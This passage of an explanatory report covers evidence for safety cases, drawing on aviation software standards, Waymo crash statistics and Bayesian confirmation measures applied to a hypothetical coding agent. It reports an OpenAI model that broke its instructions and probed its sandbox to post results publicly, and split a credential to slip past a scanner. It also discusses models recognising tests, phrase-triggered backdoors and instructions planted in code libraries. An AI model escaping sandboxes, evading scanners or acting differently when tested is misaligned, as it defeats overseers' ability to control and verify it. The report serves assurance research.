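| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 against 58 |

Direct testing can therefore now measure injuries, including serious ones. Detecting such large differences also takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's table.

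Death rates are still barely measurable over this distance. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. The category "serious injury or death" doesn't resolve the uncertainty about deaths, since most crashes in it may have caused only injuries.

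Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include trivial contacts that human drivers would never mention, so the researchers counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. No company reported a fatal crash of a highly automated car in that period. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, the comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in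 Austin, where there was little data.

Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer crashes with injuries. Both results can be right, because they cover different periods and count different things. But if a safety case used one result to support a claim about what the other measures, that result would be a proxy.

The Waymo record is also less direct than it looks as evidence about next year's cars. The company approves each software release separately, so the 271 million miles combine the records of different versions. The cities where it operates get hardly any snow, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo uses these figures as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough to put on the road.

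### Using prior evidence to reduce the testing

If engineers have good reason to trust a system before they test it, they can get by with fewer tests. Rushby describes a way to put this into numbers. Call a system "fault-free" if its requirements, assumptions, specification and implementation are all correct, so that it cannot fail. Then

chance of failure = chance that it has a fault × chance that it fails if it has one

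Rushby applies this to the emergency shutdown systems of early nuclear plants. Their engineers assumed that the system had a fault, and tested until they could claim that it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If they had been 90% confident that the system was fault-free, they would have needed only about 300 such tests, enough to claim that a faulty system would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. Multiplying that rate by the 10% chance of a fault gives the same 1 in 1,000.

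Predicting how long a system will keep running without failure is harder, because the answer depends on how often it would fail if it had a fault, which nobody knows. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only their confidence that the system is fault-free and the number of trials it has completed without failure. The method then uses whichever belief about a faulty system's failure rate gives the worst prediction. Rushby credits Strigini and Povyakalo with showing that this worst-case belief gives a faulty system a single possible failure rate. That rate lies between the extremes, because a very high rate would have caused failures in the tests and a very low one would do little harm later.

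The coding agent's access rules suit this method. Suppose an analysis of the rules leaves the company 90% confident that the agent cannot disable a safeguard, and the agent disabled none in 30,000 trial tasks. In the worst case, the chance that it will also disable none in the next 360,000 tasks, about six months' work, is 92%. If the company had instead started from Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of complete ignorance, the same trial would give a chance of 8%.

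Almost all of that difference comes from the analysis. Before the trial, the company could already claim 90%, because a fault-free system never fails however long it runs. Completing thirty thousand tasks without a failure added two percentage points. If the company had begun with 50% confidence, the same trial would have raised it to only 58%. The calculation uses conservative assumptions for what the company doesn't know, but it doesn't test the starting figure.

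That figure is hard to justify by experience. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, someone who began with no opinion of it should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The company would need eight earlier analyses, all correct, to reach 90%, and 98 to reach 99%. The analyses would also have to be similar enough to the present one to count. Rushby thinks 90% is credible for well-regulated aircraft systems, but adds that if engineers certify ten aircraft types at that level, they should expect one to contain a fault.

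He suggests that aircraft certification works because regulators initially need only enough confidence for a small fleet's first six months, not for the type's whole lifetime. Failure-free flights in those months then provide evidence to support a larger fleet for the next six. The coding agent's company could expand access in the same way. But "fault-free" has little meaning for the language model itself, because no complete specification of correct behaviour exists to check it against. The method is better suited to permissions and other conventional software around the model.

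### Whether the trials are independent

The n in the 3/n rule is the number of independent trials, which is easy to overcount. Suppose the company gets its 300,000 trials by running 3,000 different tasks 100 times each. If the agent behaves much the same way every time it sees a task, the company has learned about 3,000 situations, and its upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100,000. Repeated runs help when the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, but testers have to measure how much it varies before they can say how many independent trials they have.

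Real tasks can also share a cause of failure. An attacker might hide an instruction in a code library that the agent reads during almost every task, and hundreds of tasks could then fail on the same day. The company should therefore count its evidence about this danger as 150 days rather than 300,000 tasks, and 150 days without such a failure only show that these days make up fewer than about 1 in 50. A single failure rate per task would hide this, because the average can be low even when the failures all happen on one day.

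### Whether the trials are representative

Testing a system on one kind of task doesn't establish a limit on its failure rate for another kind. Littlewood and Strigini's predictions therefore apply only to the kind of use that was tested, and they wrote that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The problem is worse for AI models because they may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

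OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods and allowed limited internal use. The model then behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The competition's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, which should have stopped it from reaching GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted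 its entry.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own.

These cases show why the length of a trial matters as much as the number of trials. If a model needs an hour to find a way out of the sandbox, a company could run 300,000 ten-minute tests and see no escape. The resulting upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the escape rate would be correct for ten-minute tasks but would not apply to day-long ones. Any test that stops when the agent meets its first obstacle has the same limitation.

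OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards work better on known failures, but a set of cases chosen because they went wrong can't give a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the 3/n upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

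The account supports limited deployment as a source of evidence. Real use at OpenAI, with monitoring and a way to stop the model, revealed problems that the tests had missed. But the company got this direct evidence by letting the failures happen, and in the competition case other entrants had seen and used the model's submission before OpenAI withdrew it.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

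Testers can try to predict the rate of a rare failure from a smaller sample instead of waiting for it to occur. Software engineers have long done this with reliability growth models, which fit a trend to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six bugs. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet an aviation-level requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The model can predict when the program will meet the requirement, but confirming that by testing takes as long as it would without the model.

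Language models allow another kind of forecast, because they assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Testers can estimate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even when the model didn't give it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. From these 10,000 prompts, testers can forecast that the riskiest of a million will have a 1 in 1,000 chance, if the pattern holds.

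This forecast is indirect evidence, and it assumes that the trend continues beyond the sample. That assumption can fail if real users write a kind of prompt that the testers never tried, or if an update changes the model. Forecasting is also harder for agents, because countless sequences of commands may leak a password and the testers would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. A forecast is most useful as a warning, since a high predicted rate is a reason to act before the failure occurs, but a low rate needs checking against what happens in use.

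### When direct evidence is enough

For a claim that the failure rate is below some limit L, direct evidence can carry the claim without much help from inference if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Can the testers complete at least 3/L independent trials before the system changes, or 4.7/L if one of them fails?
- Do the trials match real use in their mix of tasks, their length and the access the system has?
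- Would the people or programs checking the trials recognise a failure?
- Can everyone affected tolerate the failures that might happen during the trials?

Direct testing can easily support the claim that the agent attempts to destroy data in fewer than 200 tasks per million. This takes 15,000 trials with no attempts, or about 24,000 with one, and the permission system is there to block the attempts. The agent's overall limit of 1 in 100,000 is borderline. The company would have to keep the same version for at least five months and accept that an agent right at the limit would take about three serious unauthorised actions in that time. Testing the yearly limit of 1 in 10 million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would take 30 million years without a failure, and nobody could tolerate a failure that kills 1,000 people.

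## What standards ask for each kind of claim

Trials alone are not enough to support most safety claims, so safety standards also set rules for other evidence. Air traffic control has the most explicit rules, which require a safety case to include two kinds of evidence for every claim.

### Products and processes

Under EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual*, direct evidence comes from the observable properties of a product, and backing evidence comes from the process that produced the direct evidence. A product can be a document, such as a list of hazards. Direct evidence would show that the list contains every relevant hazard and rates the consequences of each one correctly. Backing evidence would show that the analysts used an established method, reliable tools and competent people. This gives reviewers a reason to trust the list, but it doesn't make the system safe if the analysts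 missed a hazard.

The manual treats compliance with standards in the same way. Some standards specify exactly what equipment must do, and compliance with them can be direct evidence if the standard suits the application. Others, such as the ISO 9000 series on quality management, govern how a company works, and compliance with them is only backing evidence. The manual allows expert opinion where no objective evidence exists, if the author presents as backing the experts' credentials and the way they gave their opinion.

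*The Generic Safety Argument* (Fowler, 2008) teaches this method with a real change to European airspace. Because altimeters in the 1960s were inaccurate at high altitude, aircraft above about 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. Modern altimeters and autopilots made a separation of 1,000 feet possible, which would let controllers handle more traffic. The table shows some of the evidence that the smaller separation would be safe.

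| Evidence | Claim it supports | Gap between evidence and claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of how accurately aircraft over Europe held their height | Aircraft meet the height-keeping standard | Only the step from past to future flights |
| A mathematical model of collision risk | The risk meets the target when nothing fails | The model has to represent real traffic correctly |
| Four years of 1,000-foot separation over the North Atlantic | The system works in normal conditions | Different airspace |
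| Five years of simulations of 11 areas of European airspace | The system works in normal conditions | Simulated traffic |

Fowler treats all four as direct evidence, and asks for backing evidence about the methods, tools and people that produced it. Under the stricter test applied to the coding agent, the Atlantic record and the simulations are indirect because they come from a different operating context. In aviation standards, then, direct evidence is any evidence that isn't backing evidence, and it may still need a good deal of inference.

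### SW01, claim by claim

SW01 is the part of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rulebook, CAP 670, that covers software in air traffic control equipment. Its current text is in *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). Providers must meet five objectives to show that the risks of using the software are tolerable. The objectives are mandatory, but the evidence in the table comes from the CAA's guidance, and providers may use another method if the CAA agrees.

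| Objective | Direct evidence | Backing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software's safety requirements are the right ones | Every hazardous failure leads to a defence, or to a reason why none is necessary | Suitable methods, qualified staff, and a check independent of the way the requirements were derived |
| The software meets them | Testing, field experience or analysis (see the next table) | Depends on the source |
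| Each requirement can be traced through the design | Links from each requirement up to a system requirement and down to the level where someone shows that the software meets it | Unambiguous notation, and procedures that detect broken links |
| Other functions don't interfere | Analysis showing that non-safety functions cannot disturb safety functions | Methods able to find all relevant kinds of interference, and validated assumptions |
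| All the evidence concerns a known version | Records tying each item to that version, with every alteration visible | Tools that don't corrupt the records |

The second objective is the one for which providers can choose between sources:

| Source | Direct evidence that the software meets a requirement | Backing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test specifications, pass criteria and results, with an analysis of any faults found | The tests are thorough, represent real demands, and come from people independent of the designers |
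| Field experience | Service records that meet criteria set for each property | The old and new software, hardware and surroundings are identical or similar enough, and the records are complete |
| Analysis | An analysis of the design, with pass criteria, that shows the requirement is met | Qualified staff used suitable methods, someone validated the assumptions, and any model matches the design |

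Some of these backing items show that the direct evidence is relevant, as well as trustworthy. For example, the similarity of the old and new software justifies using the old record. An author who lists this similarity alongside staff qualifications may give it too little attention.

The CAA also requires every test to succeed when an author uses systematic tests to show that the software meets a requirement. The author must identify any evidence that contradicts the claim, and if nobody can resolve the contradiction, the requirement counts as unmet. Statistical tests and field records used as the main argument must reach 95% confidence, the same level as in the 3/n rule.

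### How the demands rise

SW01 has five assurance evidence levels. Providers set each requirement's level according to the worst credible result of failing to meet it. The third column of the table covers claims about what the software does; claims about speed, reliability or accuracy have their own lists.

| Level | Worst credible result | Main evidence | Scrutiny added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
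| 1 | No immediate effect on safety | Testing alone, or field experience or analysis supported by testing | Statements that the work followed good practice |
| 2 | Significant incident | As level 1 | The criteria, records and results themselves |
| 3 | Major incident | Analysis, supported by testing and sometimes field experience | Reports on whether the criteria and data were adequate |
| 4 | Serious incident | As level 3 | Assessment by an independent department |
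| 5 | Accident | Analysis, supported by testing | Assessment by an independent organisation |

The CAA considers a single argument insufficient, particularly above level 3. The author must add a second argument, produced by a separate team or based on a different form of evidence, to cover possible gaps in the main one. Some requirements also become stricter. Claims about timing, for example, need rigorous argument at level 4 and proof at level 5. Up to level 3, the test system may differ from the live one if the author assesses the differences, but at levels 4 and 5 the configurations must be identical.

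Other defences can lower the level. Monitoring lowers it by one, a redundant channel that independently meets the same requirement lowers it by two, and at least two other forms of mitigation lower it by three. Suppose the company applied this scheme to its coding agent's permission system and treated the loss of customer data as an accident. The system would start at level 5, where its claims need analysis that an outside organisation has assessed. With two other safeguards, it would drop to level 2, where tests alone could be enough. The company would then be relying on those safeguards to justify weaker evidence, so it would need good evidence that they work and don't fail together with the permission system.

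SW01 puts analysis first from level 3 upwards, whereas the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 ordinarily puts tests first. Software has too many possible inputs for testers to try them all, and analysis can sometimes cover every case, so the two standards differ less than they appear to.

That advantage disappears when nobody can analyse the software well enough. SW01 recognises this for claims about overload, when a system gets more data or work than it can handle. If the design doesn't let engineers calculate the load, analysis is not compelling at levels 4 and 5. Testing then becomes the main evidence, supported by analysis of the test cases. A language model presents much the same problem because no one can yet derive its behaviour from its internal structure. SW01's preference for analysis would therefore suit the agent's permission rules but not the model.

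### Whether SW01 is still in force

SW01 still appears to be in force, although its link to European law is out of date. The 2019 text presents the five objectives as a way to satisfy part of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), which Regulation 2017/373 has since repealed. The CAA's *CAP 670 Consultation Response* mentions a major update to account for Regulation 2017/373, which was due to apply from January 2020.

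In late 2025 the CAA (2019) page for CAP 670 still listed the 2019 amendment as current. The CAA's *ATM Regulatory Compliance and Interoperability* (2023) refers to a continuing requirement to comply with the relevant parts of CAP 670. The CAA has since begun work on modernising its air traffic rules, and its *Call for Information on Future Air Traffic Services Rulemaking* (2026) invited views until March 2026. In the EU, the repealed regulation required software assurance levels. Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, now says they "can be helpful" for linking the rigour of the evidence to the criticality of the software.

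### Matching evidence to the type of claim

SW01 grew partly out of work at the University of York, where Hawkins and Kelly later made a more general proposal in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*. They criticise standards that list suitable evidence without saying why it is suitable. They start from the claim instead, and distinguish four types of claim.

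| Type of claim | Evidence that can support it | A limit of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software meets its safety requirements | Testing or analysis | Tests may not trigger every output, and analysis depends on an accurate model |
| Each more detailed specification correctly captures the one above it | Analysis, such as a proof that the two are equivalent, or review | Review is subjective, and another reviewer may disagree |
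| The design contains no hazardous errors | Analysis, or manual review of the design | Review is subjective here too |
| Someone has assessed how the software could fail hazardously | Field experience of similar systems, for example | The earlier system's surroundings may have been different |

Testing and field experience have no role in the second and third rows, because running a program shows what it does, not whether the designers broke a requirement down correctly.

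Once a safety case's author has found a suitable type of evidence, Hawkins and Kelly ask whether the particular item can support the claim. A code review can support a claim about design errors, but not if the reviewers read the wrong version. A failure analysis that assumes one program can't interfere with another can't support its claim if the finished system allows that interference.

Their last question is whether the item can be trusted. To answer it, the author lists everything used to produce the evidence, such as people, tools and test cases, and considers how each could deviate from what was intended. For example, a test case might define the wrong output as correct, so the software passes without the required function. In the coding agent's tests with decoy passwords, the checkers might count only passwords sent in plain text and miss any that the agent encoded first. The author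 uses these possible deviations to decide what backing evidence is needed. Some authors present that backing as a separate argument about confidence.

If a piece of evidence isn't sufficient, the author can narrow the claim or add a different type of evidence, which must make up for a limitation of the first. For example, if a set of tasks leaves out an important kind of task, more tests drawn from that set won't help.

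The second and third types of claim are difficult to apply to machine learning. The coding agent's permission system has a specification and a design that reviewers can compare, but no sequence of designs leads from "never leak a password" to the numbers inside the language model. The model's behaviour comes from its training data and training method, so a standard for machine learning has to cover those instead.

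### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

Many software standards assign each program a level based on how dangerous its failure would be, and list the techniques that developers must use at that level. If developers follow the list, both they and the assessor accept that the software is safe enough. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, object that this evidence doesn't necessarily show that the software has reached the required level of safety. The assumption that it has is also hard to check against experience, because the permitted failure rates are very low, companies keep failure data to themselves, and investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents. The paper cites an analysis of software on the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft as some evidence that software developed in this way can fall short.

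Weaver and colleagues would replace the levels with a requirement that every safety-critical goal have at least two independent items of supporting evidence. The items should at least rest on different theories, as when one team runs the program and another analyses the code without running it. Two items are not independent if both rely on the same faulty diagram of the program. Companies can also use this approach to judge old or bought-in software, whose developers may not have followed the prescribed process.

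Defenders of process evidence reply that no practical test can find some faults. For example, two parts of a program might corrupt each other's data only if both write to memory in the same microsecond, which may never happen during testing. A programming rule against shared memory prevents the fault. But this example also supports the other side, because a check that the code obeys the rule is evidence about the product, and it is better evidence than a certificate that the programmers knew the rule.

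In a stronger example, an attacker plants text in a language model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it, and inspecting the model's internal numbers may not reveal the fault either. A record of where the training data came from could show whether the attacker had an opportunity to plant the text.

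Process evidence can also enter a calculation. One form of reliability evidence listed by the CAA is an estimate of N/T, where N is the number of faults remaining in the software and T is its operating time. The reasoning behind such an estimate is as follows. Suppose engineers fix each fault when it first causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of r per hour has a chance of e^(−rT) of staying hidden for T hours, so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is

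r × e^(−rT)

Suppose a fault causes failures at rate r. Its expected contribution to the software's failure rate after a period of length T is small when r is large, because the engineers have probably found the fault, and also when r is small, because it rarely causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when r = 1/T, where it equals about 0.37/T. If the software began the period with N faults, their total expected contribution is at most about 0.37N/T, so N/T is a cautious estimate of that total.

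N can be estimated from the number of faults in similar projects built in a similar way. If that experience suggests ten faults, the estimate after 100,000 hours is one failure in 10,000 hours. If it suggests only a 10% chance of a single fault, N averages 0.1 and the estimate is one failure in a million hours. For 100,000 hours without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit 30 times higher than this second estimate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average and the other a 95% limit, but they show how much a good process could add to testing.

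If the developers can't show that similar projects had so few faults, they have no basis for choosing 0.1 over 10. For a language model, it isn't even clear what counts as one fault. Process evidence is therefore most useful as indirect evidence when it comes from an established method with known results. New methods for training AI models don't yet have such a history.

### Standards for machine learning and AI

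Hawkins and colleagues at York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) in 2021. It sets out part of the safety argument for each of six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the data stage, developers must justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a pedestrian detector, this could mean using images from the right kind of camera, including night and rain, labelling them correctly and having enough pictures of children. These claims are about how developers made the system, so they are indirect evidence about what it will detect. More direct evidence comes from verification, which tests the model on data that developers kept out of training.

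AMLAS suits a component with a defined job in a defined setting. A general-purpose model has neither, so developers can't list everything its data should cover.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists the topics to address. The case must always cover some of these topics, and can omit others only if they don't apply to the product or the author gives a reason. The standard also requires measurements that show whether the case's claims remain true in use. For example, if a case relies on the vehicle misjudging the distance to a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 encounters, the company has to keep counting these errors after deployment. The count directly tests a claim that began with indirect support.

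ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles and adds to the industry's existing safety standards. Those standards mainly address faults and known limitations of conventional systems, but a trained component can give a wrong output even when nothing in it has broken. Manufacturers have to derive requirements for the AI component from the dangers to the whole vehicle, then derive requirements for the data, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

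Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places such methods in a larger case. The top level covers whether the system is ethically acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The next level covers the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, and the lowest covers the AI model itself. Habli and colleagues use AMLAS for the lowest level when the model has a narrow task. For the coding agent, a test of the model alone would support only the lowest level. The company would still have to argue that the model, permissions, monitoring and engineers are safe together, and that customers whose data are at risk are treated fairly.

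The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code for developers, in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and large-scale dangers such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Signatories have to evaluate these risks and set criteria for accepting them. Normally they define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

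### What counts as enough

None of these standards states a complete test of sufficiency. They differ in how much they fix.

| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL's manual | Direct and backing evidence, showing each claim to be true "beyond all reasonable doubt" | What would remove reasonable doubt |
| SW01 | 95% confidence for statistical evidence, and acceptable sources at each level | Which risks are tolerable, and how similar an earlier system must be |
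| Defence Standard 00-56 | An ordinary preference for tests | How much testing or analysis is convincing |
| AMLAS | The stages and the claims to support at each | How well the model must perform |
| UL 4600 | Topics to cover, and measurement in use | The pass mark for safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The steps from vehicle hazards to data and argument | Acceptable error rates |
| BIG argument | The layers of the case | Almost all thresholds |
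| EU Code of Practice | Tiers, a safety margin and conditions for comparing models | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |

Leaving these decisions open lets a standard cover many kinds of system, but it makes a safety case harder to write. Guidance from the CAA reports that everyone agreed with the principles behind SW01, but air traffic service providers were unsure how to meet its objectives. The CAA therefore decided to publish examples of acceptable arguments and evidence.

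EUROCONTROL's manual also warns about tables that state how often a hazard of each severity is allowed to occur. Users sometimes apply figures meant for a whole system to a single component. If 20 components could each cause the same accident and each uses the full allowance, the total risk could be 20 times the intended limit. A developer could make the same mistake by applying a limit for all AI misuse to each model separately.

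### Inferring acceptable risk from a similar model

Under the EU Code, a developer can also support the claim that a risk is acceptable by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". For the risk in question, the reference model has to meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
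- The developer knows enough about its abilities, tendencies, design and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
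- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a higher risk.

The developer must leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. A model that qualifies is exempt from some of the Code's usual requirements, including independent external evaluation.

This substitutes one system for another, and EUROCONTROL has a similar rule. Its manual allows authors to argue that a change leaves a service no more dangerous than before, provided they can define the earlier situation well and show, or at least reasonably assume, that it was safe. The EU Code is fairly strict about how similar the models must be but less strict about the baseline. A model on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to think it unsafe. Lee and colleagues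 found the same weakness in comparative arguments generally.

The comparison works best when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it already sells. If the smaller version has the same safeguards and scores lower on every relevant test of hacking skill, it is unlikely to be more helpful to an attacker. The comparison works less well when retraining has made the new model persist longer with difficult tasks. The new model could match the old one on short benchmarks and still break into a system that the old one would have given up on. A developer who knows about the added persistence can't ignore it, because the last condition covers known differences. But if it was an unnoticed side effect of training, short benchmarks might not reveal it, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the new model is as safe as the old one.

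## How much support indirect evidence gives

If a new model matches an older one on short hacking benchmarks, that is some evidence that it is as safe as the older one. How much evidence it is depends on how often a more dangerous model would get the same scores. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false

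A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of 1 does neither, because the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is defined the same way for direct and indirect evidence, but the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false is usually harder to estimate for indirect evidence, because there are more ways it can look good when the claim is false.

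### From a test result to a probability

Bayes' rule uses the likelihood ratio to update a probability. It works with odds, so a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the company is 80% confident that its coding agent is safe, meaning that it meets the limit on serious unauthorised actions. The company picks one long task at random from a large set of tests, and the agent passes. A safe agent would pass 95% of these tests and an unsafe one 10%, so a pass is 9.5 times as likely if the agent is safe. The odds that the agent is safe rise from 4:1 to 38:1, and the company's confidence rises to 97%.

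Now suppose an unsafe agent would recognise half of the tests as tests and behave well in all of those. It would still pass 10% of the other half, so it would pass 55% overall. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.7, and the same pass raises the company's confidence only to 87%. The company cannot tell from the test result which of the two calculations is right.

More tests would help if every unsafe agent recognised about half of them, because each new pass would multiply the odds by another 1.7. But if half of all unsafe agents recognised every test and the other half recognised none, the ratio could never exceed 2, however many tests the agent passed, and the company's confidence could never exceed 89%. To estimate the pass rate of unsafe agents, the company could train some agents to misbehave and test them. This is another substitution, since an agent trained to misbehave may be worse at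 recognising tests than one that became unsafe by accident.

Evidence can also fit a claim and still count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which someone knows they live in one of two worlds. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This fits the claim that all ravens are black, but it is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so the likelihood ratio for the claim is about 0.1. The company could make a similar mistake by treating a long list of commands blocked by its permission system as evidence that the agent is under control. Such a list is much more likely if the agent often tries forbidden things.

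The starting odds matter too. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but it raises the chance of disease only from 1% to about 9%. The average answer people give to this kind of question is 85%.

### How much the evidence added

A claim can be highly probable even if the evidence adds little support, because the company may have been almost as confident before it had the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an invented example in which passing tests raises the probability that a program is correct from the 98.5% implied by their starting assumptions to 99.5%. A faulty program would pass the same tests 33% of the time. They trace this weakness to the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether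 an output is correct. If the developers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, a faulty program passes only 13% of the time.

| What passed | Confidence before | Confidence after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that can't recognise tests | 80% | 97% | 9.5 |
| Coding agent that would recognise half of them if unsafe | 80% | 87% | 1.7 |
| Program with an unchecked specification | 98.5% | 99.5% | 3.0 |
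| Program with a testable specification | 98.9% | 99.8% | 7.5 |

Final confidence is higher for the program with the unchecked specification than for the coding agent in the top row, although the program's tests are much worse at telling good systems from bad ones. Assurance 2.0 therefore judges evidence by confirmation measures, which assess how much the evidence has added to confidence. The table gives five of these measures, with their values for the two versions of the coding agent's test. Logarithms are to base 10.

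| Measure | Calculation | No recognition | Half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log (confidence after ÷ confidence before) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Eells | confidence after − confidence before | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Good | log (likelihood ratio) | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | difference between the safe and unsafe pass rates ÷ their sum | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Shogenji | 1 − log (confidence after) ÷ log (confidence before) | 0.88 | 0.39 |

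All five measures fall sharply when the agent can recognise tests, but they can rank evidence differently. If one piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 30% and another raises that of a different claim from 80% to 97%, Keynes's and Eells's measures rank the first higher, while Good's ranks the second higher. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this because the measures require different judgements. To use Good's measure, assessors must estimate how an unsafe system would perform on the tests, which they might otherwise never consider. Assessors can also calculate Keynes's measure in a second way, from the pass rate of safe agents (95%) and the overall pass rate (78%). If the two answers differ, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against a rigid pass mark and expect assessors to use the measures mostly as a guide to qualitative judgement.

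A confirmation measure can be high for a claim even when part of the claim has no support. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the chance that the card is red is still one half. Similarly, a clean trial supports the claim that the coding agent is safe now and will still be safe after its next update, although the trial provides no evidence about the update. To avoid this problem, Bloomfield and Rushby require separate support for each part of a joint claim.

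### How doubt builds up along a chain

Indirect evidence often has to pass through several inferences before it reaches the claim. The company's claim that its new release rarely leaks secrets rests on the old release's record, and it holds if all of these are true:

- The old logs captured every leak (95% confidence).
- The new release leaks decoy passwords no more often than the old one (97%).
- The comparison in tests carries over to the live network (90%).
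- The next six months' tasks will resemble the past ones (90%).

If each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 75%. If the company doesn't know how the doubts are related, it can add them up instead. They total 28%, so the chance that all four steps hold is at least 72%. The claim could still be true if a step failed, because the new release might leak secrets only rarely anyway. The 75% is therefore the support that this argument provides, and the claim itself may be more likely than that.

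Confidence falls faster in large cases. In Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, every step in a case needs four inputs and the company has 99% confidence in each item at the bottom. Confidence is 96% after one level of argument, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four levels, when the case rests on 256 items.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a longer argument with more evidence can still be stronger than a short one, because it may replace one doubtful inference with several safer ones. For example, two inferences that each deserve 95% confidence together give about 90%, which is better than a single inference that deserves 85%. Aviation's DO-178C guidelines use this approach for critical software, where developers check the code against detailed requirements and then check those against the general ones. The extra steps help only if they are much safer than the inference they replace.

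### Arguments with two legs

An author can also add a second line of evidence for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood studied these "multi-legged" arguments in 2003, and the CAA asks for something similar in its SW01 rules.

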